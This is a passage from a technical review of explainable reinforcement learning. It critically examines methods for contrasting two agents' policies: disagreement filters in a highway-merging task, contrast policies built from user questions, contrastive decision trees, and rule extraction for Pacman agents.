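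A successful merge earns 1,000 points, a crash costs 1,000, and driving off the road costs 10. The agent's reward also has five parts, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the right lane | 5 |
| Closeness to the other car | 10 |
| Change from the starting speed | 20 |
| Change from the starting direction | 50 |
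| Progress along the road | p |

The published formula adds all five parts, which would reward the car for staying out of the right lane and for staying close to the other car. The first four parts are presumably penalties, because Huang and colleagues used negative weights in the original task and the trained cars learned to merge.

The agents differed only in p. The reference agent, called the safe agent here, had a p of 0. It slowed down and merged behind the other car. The agent with a p of 1 did the same, but the agents with a p of 2, 3 or 4 sped up and merged ahead.

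A weight of 2 can matter next to weights of 20 and 50, probably because the larger penalties hardly distinguish between the two strategies. Slowing from 15 to 12 and speeding up from 15 to 18 change the speed by the same amount, so they incur the same penalty, and a small reward for progress can then decide between them. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with adding several goals into one reward, since a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy after retraining. A developer who changed p from 1 to 2 would probably not expect the car to start cutting in front of others.

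### What the filter kept

For each value of p, Gajcin and colleagues trained two agents on the same reward for 100,000 steps, and a third for only 10,000 steps, too few for it to learn the task. They compared the first agent with the safe agent, with the second agent and with the undertrained agent. The table shows how many of the disagreements found in 1,000 episodes passed the filter.

| Progress weight p | Against the safe agent | Against the twin | Against the undertrained agent |
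|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The last two columns are control comparisons, in which the filter should find nothing. It rejected all 18,451 disagreements from their eight pairs of agents. In the first column, the filter found preference differences exactly where the two cars used different strategies. It kept nothing when p was 1 and both cars merged behind. Gajcin and colleagues confirmed the strategies separately by measuring each car's average speed and its position relative to the other car at the merge.

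The number of times two agents disagree is a poor measure of how much their driving styles differ. Twins with the same reward and the same amount of training still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. When p was 1, the agent disagreed with its twin almost twice as often as with the safe agent, which had learned from a different reward. A buyer who saw only the counts might conclude that the agent drove less like its twin than like the safe agent.

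Research on how these agents learn helps explain the high counts. Gajcin and colleagues trained theirs with DQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly such an agent's preferred actions change as it learns Atari video games. A single update of the network changed the preferred action in about 10% of states, and still did so in about 5% late in training, when the agent's scores had stopped changing. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

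Two copies of one agent, saved a single update apart, can disagree in a noticeable share of states without either being better. Schaul and colleagues found more of these disagreements where the best and second-best Q-values were close, and fewer under a training method that widens the gap. The confidence condition is meant to remove such near ties. It probably accounts for most of the zeros among the twins, because two competent agents with the same reward should value most states similarly and would often meet the other two conditions.

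The number of disagreements that pass the filter is also a poor measure of how much two driving styles differ. The agents with a p of 2, 3 and 4 all merged ahead of the other car, yet the share that passed was 7%, 9% and 34%, respectively. When p was 2, the filter removed 93% of the disagreements even though the two cars being compared had opposite strategies. A positive count in this experiment did indicate a real difference in strategy, but the count did not rise in proportion to aggressiveness.

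The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Four of the control totals are exactly 2,000 or 3,000, or one more than 2,000, as one would expect if nearly every episode played out the same way, with two or three disagreements each time. A result of 0 of 2,000 may then mean that the filter rejected two situations a thousand times each. More varied traffic would have made a harder test. The original task had 21,216 traffic set-ups, which varied the other car's lane, distance, speed and acceleration.

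The controls also leave out the case a buyer is most likely to face, in which two agents differ in both style and skill. The undertrained agent never learned to merge at all. A more useful test would apply the filter to a cautious car that merges well and a fast car that merges well nine times out of ten. Gajcin and colleagues also do not break down the rejections by condition, so their results do not establish that all three are needed.

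### From end states to a sentence

The last step turns the remaining disagreements into text. For each feature of the state, such as speed, the method lists its value at the end of A's branches and at the end of B's. It then runs a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within the pairs is larger than chance would explain:

t = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average difference between A's value and B's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and n is the number of pairs. If the p-value is below 0.05, the explanation includes the feature and the direction of the difference. For a cautious policy A and a faster policy B, the explanation was that A prefers states with "x smaller, y smaller, h smaller, v smaller, u larger" than B does.

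A buyer would first need to know that x is the car's sideways position, y its position along the road, h its heading, v its speed and u its steering angle. The sentence then roughly means that after ten steps, the cautious car is slower, not as far along the road or into the right lane, and pointing in a slightly different direction. That is accurate, but it omits the only fact a passenger would care about, that A merges behind the other car and B merges ahead of it. The method tests each feature separately, and none of the features is the distance between the cars.

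The word "prefers" is also too strong. Only the weight on progress differed between the agents, and both had the same penalty for turning, so A's larger steering angle is probably a side effect of where it was in the manoeuvre. The method cannot distinguish an outcome that an agent seeks from a side effect, so changing one weight produced a list of five preferences.

The sentence also gives no amounts. With 927 pairs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If A ended up slower by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, t would be about 3, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. No passenger would notice a difference of 0.1 at a speed of 15. If many of the pairs are near copies of one another, the test also counts the same evidence many times, which makes the p-value too low.

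*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) had already offered a more useful kind of explanation. In it, a robot plans a route through a building and explains why it rejected an alternative. For example, another route might be 5 minutes shorter but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4, and the time saved is not worth the extra risk. In an experiment, these explanations made people significantly better at judging whether the robot's plan was the best one for a given set of preferences. For the merge, a buyer might read that B finishes two seconds sooner but leaves half as much room. However, a designer has to decide in advance which quantities people care about, and a buyer may not yet know that room matters. The method of Gajcin and colleagues needs no such list, but it reports whatever numbers the agent happens to receive.

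An average can also hide how a car's strategy depends on the traffic. A car might merge behind others in dense traffic and ahead of them when there is space, but the sentence would give only one direction for each feature. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of omission misleads people. Participants who had seen a car use only one strategy in a type of situation tended to assume that it always would. They were worse at predicting when it would do the opposite than people who had seen no examples of that situation.

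Unlike video clips, the sentence also works for tasks with nothing to film. A developer who knows the variables could use it as a quick check after changing a reward, but a taxi company would learn more from watching one of the disagreements that passed the filter.

### Problems with the conditions

The confidence condition depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the earlier example were a tenth as large, both agents would act as before, and their rescaled values would not change. But A's Q-values would be 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and its confidence would drop from 0.95 to 0.31, while B's would drop from 0.88 to 0.34. The average would be 0.33, so the filter would discard a disagreement it had kept.

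Rescaling the Q-values first would make this worse. With five actions and Q-values between 0 and 1, confidence peaks at e / (e + 4), or about 0.40, when one action has a value of 1 and the other four have 0. No disagreement could reach the threshold of 0.8. Gajcin and colleagues describe the rescaling only for the valuations, and the disagreements that passed the threshold must have had Q-values on a larger scale. Anyone who reimplements the method and rescales everything will get zero for every pair of agents, which could easily be mistaken for a finding that no preferences differ.

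On a large scale, by contrast, the condition becomes too easy to meet. If the other four actions are tied, the best one reaches a confidence of 0.8 with a lead of only ln 16, or about 2.8 points, in a task where merging earns 1,000.

Another problem with averaging is that one agent's high confidence can offset the other's low confidence. If B's confidence is 0.99, A needs only 0.62 for the average to exceed the threshold. Requiring each agent to exceed the threshold separately would fix this.

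Confidence is also a poor measure of how strongly each agent opposes the other's choice, which is what the condition is meant to capture. Suppose A values slowing down and changing nothing at 12 each, and every other action, including B's choice of speeding up, at 5. A's confidence is 0.50 because it has two equally good options, and the average with B's 0.88 is 0.69. The filter discards the disagreement even though A rates speeding up far below either option.

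A simpler measure would be how much each agent expects to lose by taking the other's action, as a share of the range of its Q-values. In the original example, A would lose 7 out of 40 and B would lose 10 out of 50, or 0.18 and 0.20. These numbers would stay the same if all rewards were a tenth as large, and A's number would not change if it had a second good option. A single extreme Q-value could still distort them, as it can the last-state score.

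The second condition can remove the differences the method is meant to find, because agents with different preferences often value the same situation differently. A cautious agent may value a state with another car alongside at 0.55, while a fast agent that sees a chance to get ahead values it at 0.76. The 0.21 gap comes entirely from their preferences, but the filter treats it as a sign of unequal skill. This may be one reason the filter discarded so many disagreements between cars with opposite strategies.

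The third condition has the reverse weakness and can let mistakes through. It considers how each agent values its own end state but not how it values the other's. Suppose A values its own end state at 0.80 and B's at 0.95, while B values its own at 0.84 and A's at 0.60. The disagreement passes because 0.80 and 0.84 are close enough. Yet both agents value B's end state more highly, so A probably made a mistake. The last-state score uses all four values, and a filter could use them too, by keeping a disagreement only if each agent values its own end state above the other's.

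All these values are the agents' own estimates. In the earlier case where B got stuck, the filter worked because B gave its poor position a low value of 0.55. If B had wrongly valued it at 0.84, the filter would have classified the disagreement as a difference in preference. Badly trained agents are the most likely to make such errors, so the filter is least reliable where detecting a lack of skill matters most. It would be safer to judge the end states by a measure independent of both agents, such as the number of crashes that follow.

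Someone also has to choose the three thresholds. Gajcin and colleagues suggest an α between 0.8 and 1 and a β and γ of at most 0.1, and they list the method's dependence on these values as a limitation. They did not report how the counts change with other values. If an agent's Q-values run from −1,000 to 1,000, a difference of 0.1 of that range is 200 points, which is a lot to overlook in a task where the progress weight is at most 4.

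### Testing with people

Gajcin and colleagues tested the filter but not whether the explanations help anyone. A suitable experiment already exists for single agents. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four highway agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right lane. They asked 127 people which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Some participants saw only short videos, while others saw still images with bars for the separate rewards, like the charts in the COViz studies.

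The bars improved people's answers significantly, but small differences in preference were still hard to spot. One agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people recognised that this agent put speed first. Someone guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Videos of randomly chosen moments | 18% |
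| Videos of moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% |
| Images of randomly chosen moments, with bars | 44% |
| Images of moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, with bars | 55% |

The reward in the merging task already has five named parts, so a developer could train the agents to keep a separate Q-value for each. The bars for a disagreement would then show that progress counts for more in B's choice than in A's. This is the actual difference between the agents, and it is never stated directly in the explanation sentence. A study could show one group the sentence, another the bars and a third a clip of the disagreement, then ask which car puts speed first. The existing results don't show which group would do best.

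### Later work on competing goals

Later research on agents with several goals measures the return on each goal separately instead of adding the returns into one reward, which offers another way to tell skill from preference. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. If one car merges faster than another and also keeps a larger distance, any buyer who cares only about those two things should choose it. If it merges faster but keeps a smaller distance, the choice depends on the buyer. This test uses measured results, so errors in an agent's estimates of its own future returns cannot affect it. But it compares whole policies and cannot identify the situations in which they differ.

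Mone and colleagues start from a set of policies in which none dominates another, and look for pairs that earn similar returns on every goal but behave differently. They record 50 trajectories for each policy and use a neural network to place policies with similar behaviour close together. Among 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot, they found two with almost the same returns, one that lunged forward with large, abrupt movements and one that stayed upright and moved smoothly. Their method can search a large set of policies, whereas Gajcin and colleagues could compare only two at a time. It can't determine whether a difference matters, so they leave that judgment to people who know how the robot will be used.

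Ivana Dusparic, who worked on the merging study, also co-authored *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), which presents a method for finding which behaviours produce a trade-off between goals. Rajapakse and colleagues note that explanation methods for agents with several goals are still scarce. They cut an agent's trajectories into 20-step pieces, group similar pieces, and train new agents on the recorded data, leaving out one group each time. If a new agent does better on one goal and worse on another, the missing behaviour was probably part of the trade-off. For example, a simulated cheetah that never saw long leaps might run more slowly but save energy. If the agent does worse on every goal, they warn that the cause may simply be poorer training data. The reasoning resembles the distinction between preference and ability, but the method requires training a new agent for every group.

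## Contrasting expected outcomes with a user's own plan

DISAGREEMENTS and Gajcin and colleagues' filter both compare two trained agents, but often a user has only one agent and an idea of what it should do instead. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may want to know why it waits behind a lorry instead of overtaking. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes turning such a question into a second policy, called the contrast policy, and comparing the expected outcomes of the two policies.

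In the example, an agent must get from the bottom left corner of a grid to the top right. It can move up, down, left or right, but a move occasionally lands it on the wrong tile. Each move carries a small penalty, entering a forest carries a slightly larger one, and reaching the goal earns a large reward. One part of the grid contains traps and a monster, which approaches as soon as the agent enters that part. Stepping into a trap or next to the monster ends the episode with a large penalty. The agent goes up and then right, and the user asks why it doesn't instead go right until it hits a wall, then up.

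### Turning the question into a policy

The agent already has a Q-value for every action. The method adds a bonus, B, to the Q-values of the actions in the question:

Q_c(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

The contrast policy chooses actions from these new values the same way the agent chooses from the old ones. Suppose going up from the starting corner has a Q-value of 60 and going right has 52. A bonus of 8.8 raises the value of going right to 60.8, so the contrast policy goes right. At the wall, the bonus applies to going up instead.

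To obtain B, the method simulates the user's plan, gives a reward for each action that follows it, and learns the total future value of those rewards. The published formula for the reward is:

r(s) = (γ_c / γ) · w(s) · [R(s, u) − R(s, a)] · (1 + ε)

Here u is the action the user asked about, a is the agent's own choice, and R is the ordinary reward for a single step. The agent's discount factor is γ, and the bonus has a separate discount factor, γ_c. The margin ε > 0 sets how strongly the contrast policy favours the user's action. The weight w(s) depends on how far s is from the state in which the user asked the question.

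This formula contradicts its stated purpose. The term in brackets should be the amount the user's action needs to overtake the agent's. But if going up has a reward of −1 and going right into a forest has a reward of −3, the brackets contain −3 − (−1) = −2. With ε at 0.1 and the other factors at 1, the intended bonus becomes a penalty of 2.2, and the contrast policy avoids the user's action even more than the agent does. If both moves have the same reward, as most moves in the grid do, the bonus is zero and the user's question has no effect.

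Swapping the two rewards would correct the sign, but the formula would still compare only immediate rewards, whereas the agent chooses by Q-values. A bonus equal to the gap between the two Q-values plus the margin would fit the description. In the starting corner, this would be 8 × 1.1 = 8.8. The factor γ_c / γ is also a problem because setting γ_c to 0 removes the bonus altogether. According to the paper, that setting should make the agent follow the question strictly near the current state.

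The weight makes the bonus fade with distance:

w(s) = e^(−(d/σ)²)

At d = σ, the weight is 0.37, and at d = 3σ it is about 0.0001. The contrast policy therefore follows the user's plan at first and later returns to the agent's own policy. The user learns what would happen if the agent followed their plan temporarily.

The fading can also cut a plan short. Suppose σ is five tiles, each bonus counts only for the move it rewards, and the gap stays at 8 along the bottom of the grid. Two tiles from the start, the bonus has shrunk from 8.8 to 7.5, which is below the gap, so the contrast policy turns upward well before the wall. With ε at 0.5, the bonus starts at 12 and is still 8.4 three tiles from the start, enough to reach a wall one tile further on.

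Van der Waa and colleagues used a bonus for following the user's plan instead of forcing the agent to carry it out, which would be simpler. The bonus lets the contrast policy depart from the plan where another action leads to more reward in the long run. For example, it may avoid a trap on the planned route. This tests the user's general idea fairly, but a user who wanted to know about that exact route gets an answer about a different one. Showing the simulated route next to the explanation would at least let the user see the change.

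*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the contrast policy as program code. The paper demonstrates this on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. When a user asks why the agent doesn't use a simple on-off controller, one model writes the controller, another checks that it matches the request, and a third helps to fix errors. In the paper's example, the simulator runs the controller for 200 seconds and then returns control to the agent. Users can also ask for more conservative behaviour without naming an action. The system then moves each pump's voltage only part of the way, such as 30%, towards the agent's setting at each step. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation.

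### From two simulations to an explanation

Both policies start from the same state. At each step, each policy chooses an action, and a transition model predicts the most likely next state from the current state and that action. Repeating this for a set number of steps produces one trajectory for each policy. If the rules of the environment aren't available, a separate machine learning model can learn them from experience.

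A trajectory consists of coordinates and numerical rewards, which mean little to most users, so a set of yes-or-no classifiers translates each state into concepts that a developer has chosen, such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". A second translation covers the outcomes of actions, such as reaching the goal, each of which the developer marks as good or bad. The agent doesn't use these concepts to make decisions, so they don't change its behaviour.

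Suppose the grid is five tiles wide and five tall. The agent's route up the left side crosses one forest tile and then follows the top edge to the goal, for a total of eight moves. The user's route passes a trap near the bottom right corner, and the monster catches the agent two moves after it turns up. The lists of consequences would be:

| Consequence | Agent's policy (up, then right) | Contrast policy (right, then up) |
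|---|---|---|
| Next to a wall | yes | yes |
| Next to the forest | yes | no |
| In the forest | yes | no |
| At the goal | yes | no |
| Next to a trap | no | yes |
| Next to the monster | no | yes |

The set difference contains everything on the agent's list that is missing from the other one, which here is being next to the forest, being in it and reaching the goal. The symmetric difference contains everything that is on only one of the two lists, so it also includes the trap and the monster. The wall is on both lists and drops out. A finished explanation based on the symmetric difference could read:

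> The agent goes up and then right. It has to go through the forest, but it reaches the goal. If it went right until the wall and then up, it would avoid the forest, but it would pass a trap and end up next to the monster.

If the explanation gave only the set difference, it would leave out the last sentence. The user could infer that the other route doesn't reach the goal but would not learn why.

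The same comparison can expose a mistake by the agent. If the contrast policy had reached the goal without meeting the monster, the goal would be on both lists, so the set difference would contain only the forest. This would be a sign that the user's route may be better.

The lists record whether something happened but not how often or how soon. If one route crosses a single forest tile and the other crosses ten, the comparison omits "in the forest" because it applies to both. Feature averages like those of Gajcin and colleagues would keep the amounts, but in terms few users can understand. The explanation also depends on how many steps are simulated. After six moves, the monster has caught the agent on the user's route, but the agent's own route is still two moves short of the goal, so a six-step explanation would not mention the goal.

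### What people preferred and what they understood

In a pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people chose from pairs of example explanations the one that better helped them understand the grid agent's behaviour. Each explanation covered either the next action only or the policy, and gave either every consequence or only the set difference from the second-best action or policy. Participants then indicated which properties had guided their choices, such as an explanation's length or whether it covered immediate or distant consequences.

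Survey participants preferred explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The preference for plenty of information is a problem for a method that uses contrasts to keep explanations short. Participants may have preferred explanations of strategy partly because the best next move in the example grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey also used the agent's second-best option as the contrast, so the results provide little evidence about contrast policies built from a user's own question.

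The survey asked what people found helpful but did not test what they understood, and the two may not match, as in the COViz studies. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) showed 45 people a fictional system's advice on insulin doses, with a contrasting rule, a pair of contrasting examples or no explanation. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor behind the advice and felt they understood the system better, but they were not significantly better at predicting its advice in new situations. Across all participants, the correlation between reported understanding and correct predictions was −0.007. In a second experiment with 45 other people, the advice was right only two-thirds of the time. Explanations made people follow it more often but did not significantly improve their decisions.

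*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people to identify the goals of four Ms. Pacman agents, each trained with a different goal, from four types of explanation. People were right 53.0% of the time with videos of similar situations from the agent's training, and 28.7% of the time with a sentence describing the agent's next action, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they rated their understanding of the two almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. The two types that covered a longer stretch of the future did better than the two that covered only the next action, which gives some support to explaining agents by their expected outcomes.

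*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared explanations that added useful information about when to claim a US Social Security pension with ones that added nothing. The 189 participants found both equally satisfying, but those who received useful information made smaller errors in a later test. Conversely, participants in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) were dissatisfied with explanations that measurably improved their understanding of game-playing agents.

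*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends tests with right and wrong answers, such as asking people to predict an agent's next actions or identify its goal. For the grid agent, researchers could move the monster and ask people which route the agent would take and whether their own route would now reach the goal.

### Errors in the simulation

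Users tend to ask about the part of the environment where a learned transition model has the least training data. For example, an agent that always goes up from the starting corner produces thousands of examples of going up and hardly any of going right. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, calculated how large the resulting error can be in a simplified setting with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Suppose the agent's actions vary randomly around its usual choice with a variance of v. A model with an average squared error of δ on those actions can have an error of δ/v on a wider range of actions with a variance of 1. If v is 0.01, the error can be 100 times as large, though many models will do better. If v is zero, the data cannot show what any other action would do. Training the model on random moves as well as the agent's own would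 reduce the risk. In medicine, where random treatments are not an option, researchers can instead infer outcomes from recorded episodes.

Small errors also add up, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains. If each prediction had an independent 95% chance of being right, an eight-step trajectory would be entirely correct 66% of the time, and a 20-step trajectory only 36%. The user may not notice anything wrong, since a model can produce a coherent future and still rank the alternative actions incorrectly (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

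Even with a perfect model, showing only the most likely trajectory can hide a serious risk. Suppose a route passes a trap on five moves, each with a 10% chance of slipping into it. The most likely next tile is always the safe one, so the explanation mentions being next to a trap but never being in one, even though the agent has a 41% chance of falling in. Van der Waa and colleagues mention a Markov chain, which keeps the probabilities of the different transitions, as an alternative to a single trajectory. A developer could also simulate each policy 1,000 times and report how often each outcome occurred.

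An accurate simulation can still fail to explain the agent's choice, because the agent may have learned to expect something else. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, give the example of a poorly trained blackjack agent that overestimated its risk of going bust and stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation with the real odds would not reveal that mistaken expectation. They also proved that Q-values alone are not enough to recover what an agent expects. If two actions lead to different places but both have a Q-value of 2, you can't tell from that value which place the agent expects to reach.

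The proposed solution keeps a second set of estimates during training, which records the expected number of visits to each state after each action. For an agent that stores its Q-values in a table, multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and adding up the results gives exactly the agent's Q-values. This information would help a developer find out why an agent made a mistake, but a user deciding whether to rely on a route needs to know what will actually happen. The expected visits also assume that the agent returns to its own policy after one action, so they don't directly show what would happen under a longer plan.

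### What an answer leaves out

An explanation can only include outcomes that a developer has created a concept for. If a driving agent has concepts for crashes and red lights but not for hard braking, two policies that differ only in comfort produce identical lists. A user could easily take an empty difference to mean that the choice doesn't matter. The classifiers can also make mistakes, and a single false alarm is enough to put a concept on the list. If a classifier wrongly detected a trap in 2% of states and its errors were independent, it would add a nonexistent trap to about a third of 20-step trajectories.

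Each answer also covers only one starting state. A single trajectory can't show what the agent would do if the monster started somewhere else, although van der Waa and colleagues say the longer explanations describe the policy. In the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, most participants mentioned that it was difficult to apply explanations of individual decisions to new situations. Asking the same question from 100 starting states would be more informative. The user's route might end next to the monster in 80 of them and reach the goal sooner in the other 20, which would show when the agent's caution is worthwhile.

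The user also has to think of the question. DISAGREEMENTS searches for differences without user input, but a passenger who never considers overtaking on the left will not ask why the car doesn't do it.

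## Stating policy differences as decision trees and rules

A written description of how two cars differ can cover every state, whereas clips and users' questions can both miss the situation in which the cars differ most. For example, "the new car drives like the old one but slows down in fog" applies to all foggy roads, including ones that no simulation visited. Researchers have expressed these descriptions as decision trees and lists of rules.

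### A tree that refers to a known policy

A decision tree is a series of questions about the state, each leading to another question or to a final answer, called a leaf. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions on the way to a leaf. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared two kinds of tree. A complete tree gives the agent's action in every state:

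e_complete(s) = π(s)

A contrastive tree gives the agent's action only where it departs from a contrast policy π_c that the reader already knows:

e_contrastive(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π_c(s), otherwise "same as π_c"

Suppose a player called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and she stays put if a wall blocks that move. Bob goes right if his horizontal position is below 5, and otherwise moves like Alice. The complete tree for Bob has five leaves:

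- Is the horizontal position below 5?
  - Yes: go right
  - No: is the vertical position below 10?
    - Yes: is the square above blocked?
      - Yes: stay put
      - No: go up
    - No: is the square below blocked?
      - Yes: stay put
      - No: go down

The contrastive tree has two:

- Is the horizontal position below 5?
  - Yes: go right
  - No: same as Alice

A contrastive tree can also be larger than the complete tree. If Bob always tries to go up, even against a wall, his complete tree is a single leaf. The contrastive tree needs three leaves, because Alice tries to go up only when her vertical position is below 10 and nothing blocks her. Describing a policy by reference to a known one saves space only if the two share some complicated behavior.

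### Predicting moves in a maze

Narayanan and colleagues tested both kinds of tree on a 20 × 20 maze, with Alice's rule as the contrast policy. Participants had to memorise the rule and answer five practice questions about it correctly. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% still remembered it.

In each question, participants saw a tree and a marked position in the maze, and predicted which of five actions the agent would take there. The researchers generated the agents' policies at random instead of training them, to control the size of both trees. Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five leaves, and large trees had a depth of 5 and nine or ten leaves. The study used two policies for each of the four combinations of size. Every participant answered four questions with complete trees and four with contrastive trees.

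The researchers recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 36 who twice failed the practice questions on reading trees. The results therefore come from people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees, and many passengers would not be comfortable with them.

Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and so used response time as their main measure. They also asked how difficult each prediction was. The table shows which kind of tree did significantly better on each measure, with p-values in brackets.

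| Complete tree / contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small / small | neither (0.052) | complete (0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small / large | complete (0.004) | complete (0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large / small | neither (0.68) | neither (0.23) | 84% | 92% |
| Large / large | complete (0.00007) | neither (0.11) | 90% | 80% |

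Complete trees were better on at least one measure whenever they were no larger than the contrastive trees. When they were about twice as large, the two kinds did not differ significantly. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but with about 50 pairs of answers in each row, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. Contrastive trees had the higher accuracy only in the row where they were much smaller than the complete trees.

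Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, but the evidence for this is weak. A test in their appendix, which seems to compare questions that required Alice's rule with questions that did not, showed no significant difference (p = 0.60). Other tests there suggest that size was a bigger problem for contrastive trees (p = 0.000004) than for complete ones, where the effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.048).

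The researchers expect contrastive trees to do better when a complete tree is too large to read. This is plausible for a driving agent, whose complete tree might need thousands of leaves, but the study used only trees that fit on a screen.

### Why contrast helped in other studies

Contrast helped people pick the better policy in Amitai and Amir's Frogger study and in the work of Solomon and colleagues on policy updates. Those studies used a different task, so their findings don't necessarily conflict with these results. To predict Bob's move at a horizontal position of 12, a reader of the contrastive tree has to recall what Alice would do there, while the complete tree gives the answer directly. To find out how Bob differs from Alice, the reader needs only one leaf of the contrastive tree, but would have to compare every leaf of the complete tree with Alice's rule.

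The studies also differed in what the non-contrastive explanations left out. Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries can omit the disagreements, so contrastive clips gave the Frogger viewers information that the other group lacked. In the maze, both trees described the whole policy to anyone who knew Alice's rule, so they differed only in format. The maze study is therefore evidence against using contrast to shorten a description that people could already read in full, but it doesn't show that contrast is unhelpful for choosing between agents.

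Familiarity with the old version could matter too. Participants had learned Alice's rule minutes earlier, whereas someone who has driven with the old version of a car for years may recall what it does without effort. A study could test this by asking owners of the old version where the new one behaves differently. That question is also closer to the decision they face.

### Rules from two Pacman agents

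In the maze study, the researchers wrote the policies themselves and could easily turn them into trees. A trained neural network has no such rules to copy, so a method has to infer them from the agent's behaviour. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, did this for agents playing Pacman. Their method works as follows:

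1. The agent plays 600 episodes, and the method records each state and the action the agent took.
2. The method divides numerical features, such as the distance to a ghost, into ranges.
3. For a sample of the decisions, a tool called LIME makes small changes to the state and checks how the agent's choice responds. This gives an estimate of how much each feature matters.
4. A rule-learning algorithm called RIPPER searches for combinations of features that predict an action, favouring the features that LIME rated as important.
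5. The method discards any rule that is less than 90% accurate or applies in less than 1% of states.

Some rules describe when the agent takes an action and others describe when it avoids one. For example, one agent went north if there was a pellet to the north, a particular ghost to the west, and no wall in either direction. It avoided going north if there was a wall there.

Tappler and colleagues used the rules to compare agents trained with two standard methods. DQN, the method from the merging experiment, learns Q-values, while PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. In this game, eating a capsule makes the ghosts scared for a while, and the agent earns 200 points for eating a scared ghost. Running into any other ghost costs 500 points and ends the episode. The researchers had noticed from watching the games that the PPO agents chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into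 ones that were not scared. They then counted how often two kinds of feature appeared in the rules:

| Level | Any ghost feature: DQN / PPO | Whether a ghost is scared: DQN / PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 82% / 78% | 60% / 21% |
| Medium | 72% / 67% | 45% / 24% |
| Original | 62% / 50% | 13% / 5% |

Both kinds of agent took ghosts into account about equally often, but the PPO agents' rules rarely depended on whether a ghost was scared. This finding is more useful than a list of disagreements because it suggests a cause. A developer could then check whether the PPO agents had learned to tell dangerous ghosts from harmless ones.

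The counts are still indirect evidence. On the original level, even the DQN agents' rules mentioned scared ghosts only 13% of the time, less often than the PPO agents' rules did on the small level. If the counts alone determined recklessness, those DQN agents should have been more reckless than the PPO agents on the small level, but the researchers did not report whether they were. The researchers also identified avoided actions differently, using the lowest Q-value for DQN and the lowest probability for PPO.

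A developer could easily test this explanation by taking a state with a ghost next to the agent, changing only whether the ghost is scared, and checking whether the agent's action changes. If the PPO agent moved towards the ghost either way, this would confirm the explanation without relying on the extracted rules.

The comparison also can't show that PPO itself makes agents reckless. Tappler and colleagues used different settings for the two methods, including a discount factor of 0.95 for DQN and 0.9 for PPO. PPO's lower discount factor gives an agent less reason to avoid ending the game early.

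### Distances between logic programs

Counting features shows what two agents attend to but not how often their rules lead to different actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between sets of rules directly. A person first defines the terms the rules may use, such as "carrying a shelf" or "another agent to the east". A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the recorded actions. For a warehouse robot, one rule was to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

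The first measure, syntactic distance, compares the wording of the rules. For an action a, let B₁ and B₂ be the sets of conditions under which the two programs recommend a:

syntactic distance = 1 − |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|

The fraction is the number of conditions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Averaging over all actions gives the distance between the programs.

The second measure, semantic distance, compares what the programs recommend in the same state. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions that they recommend, then:

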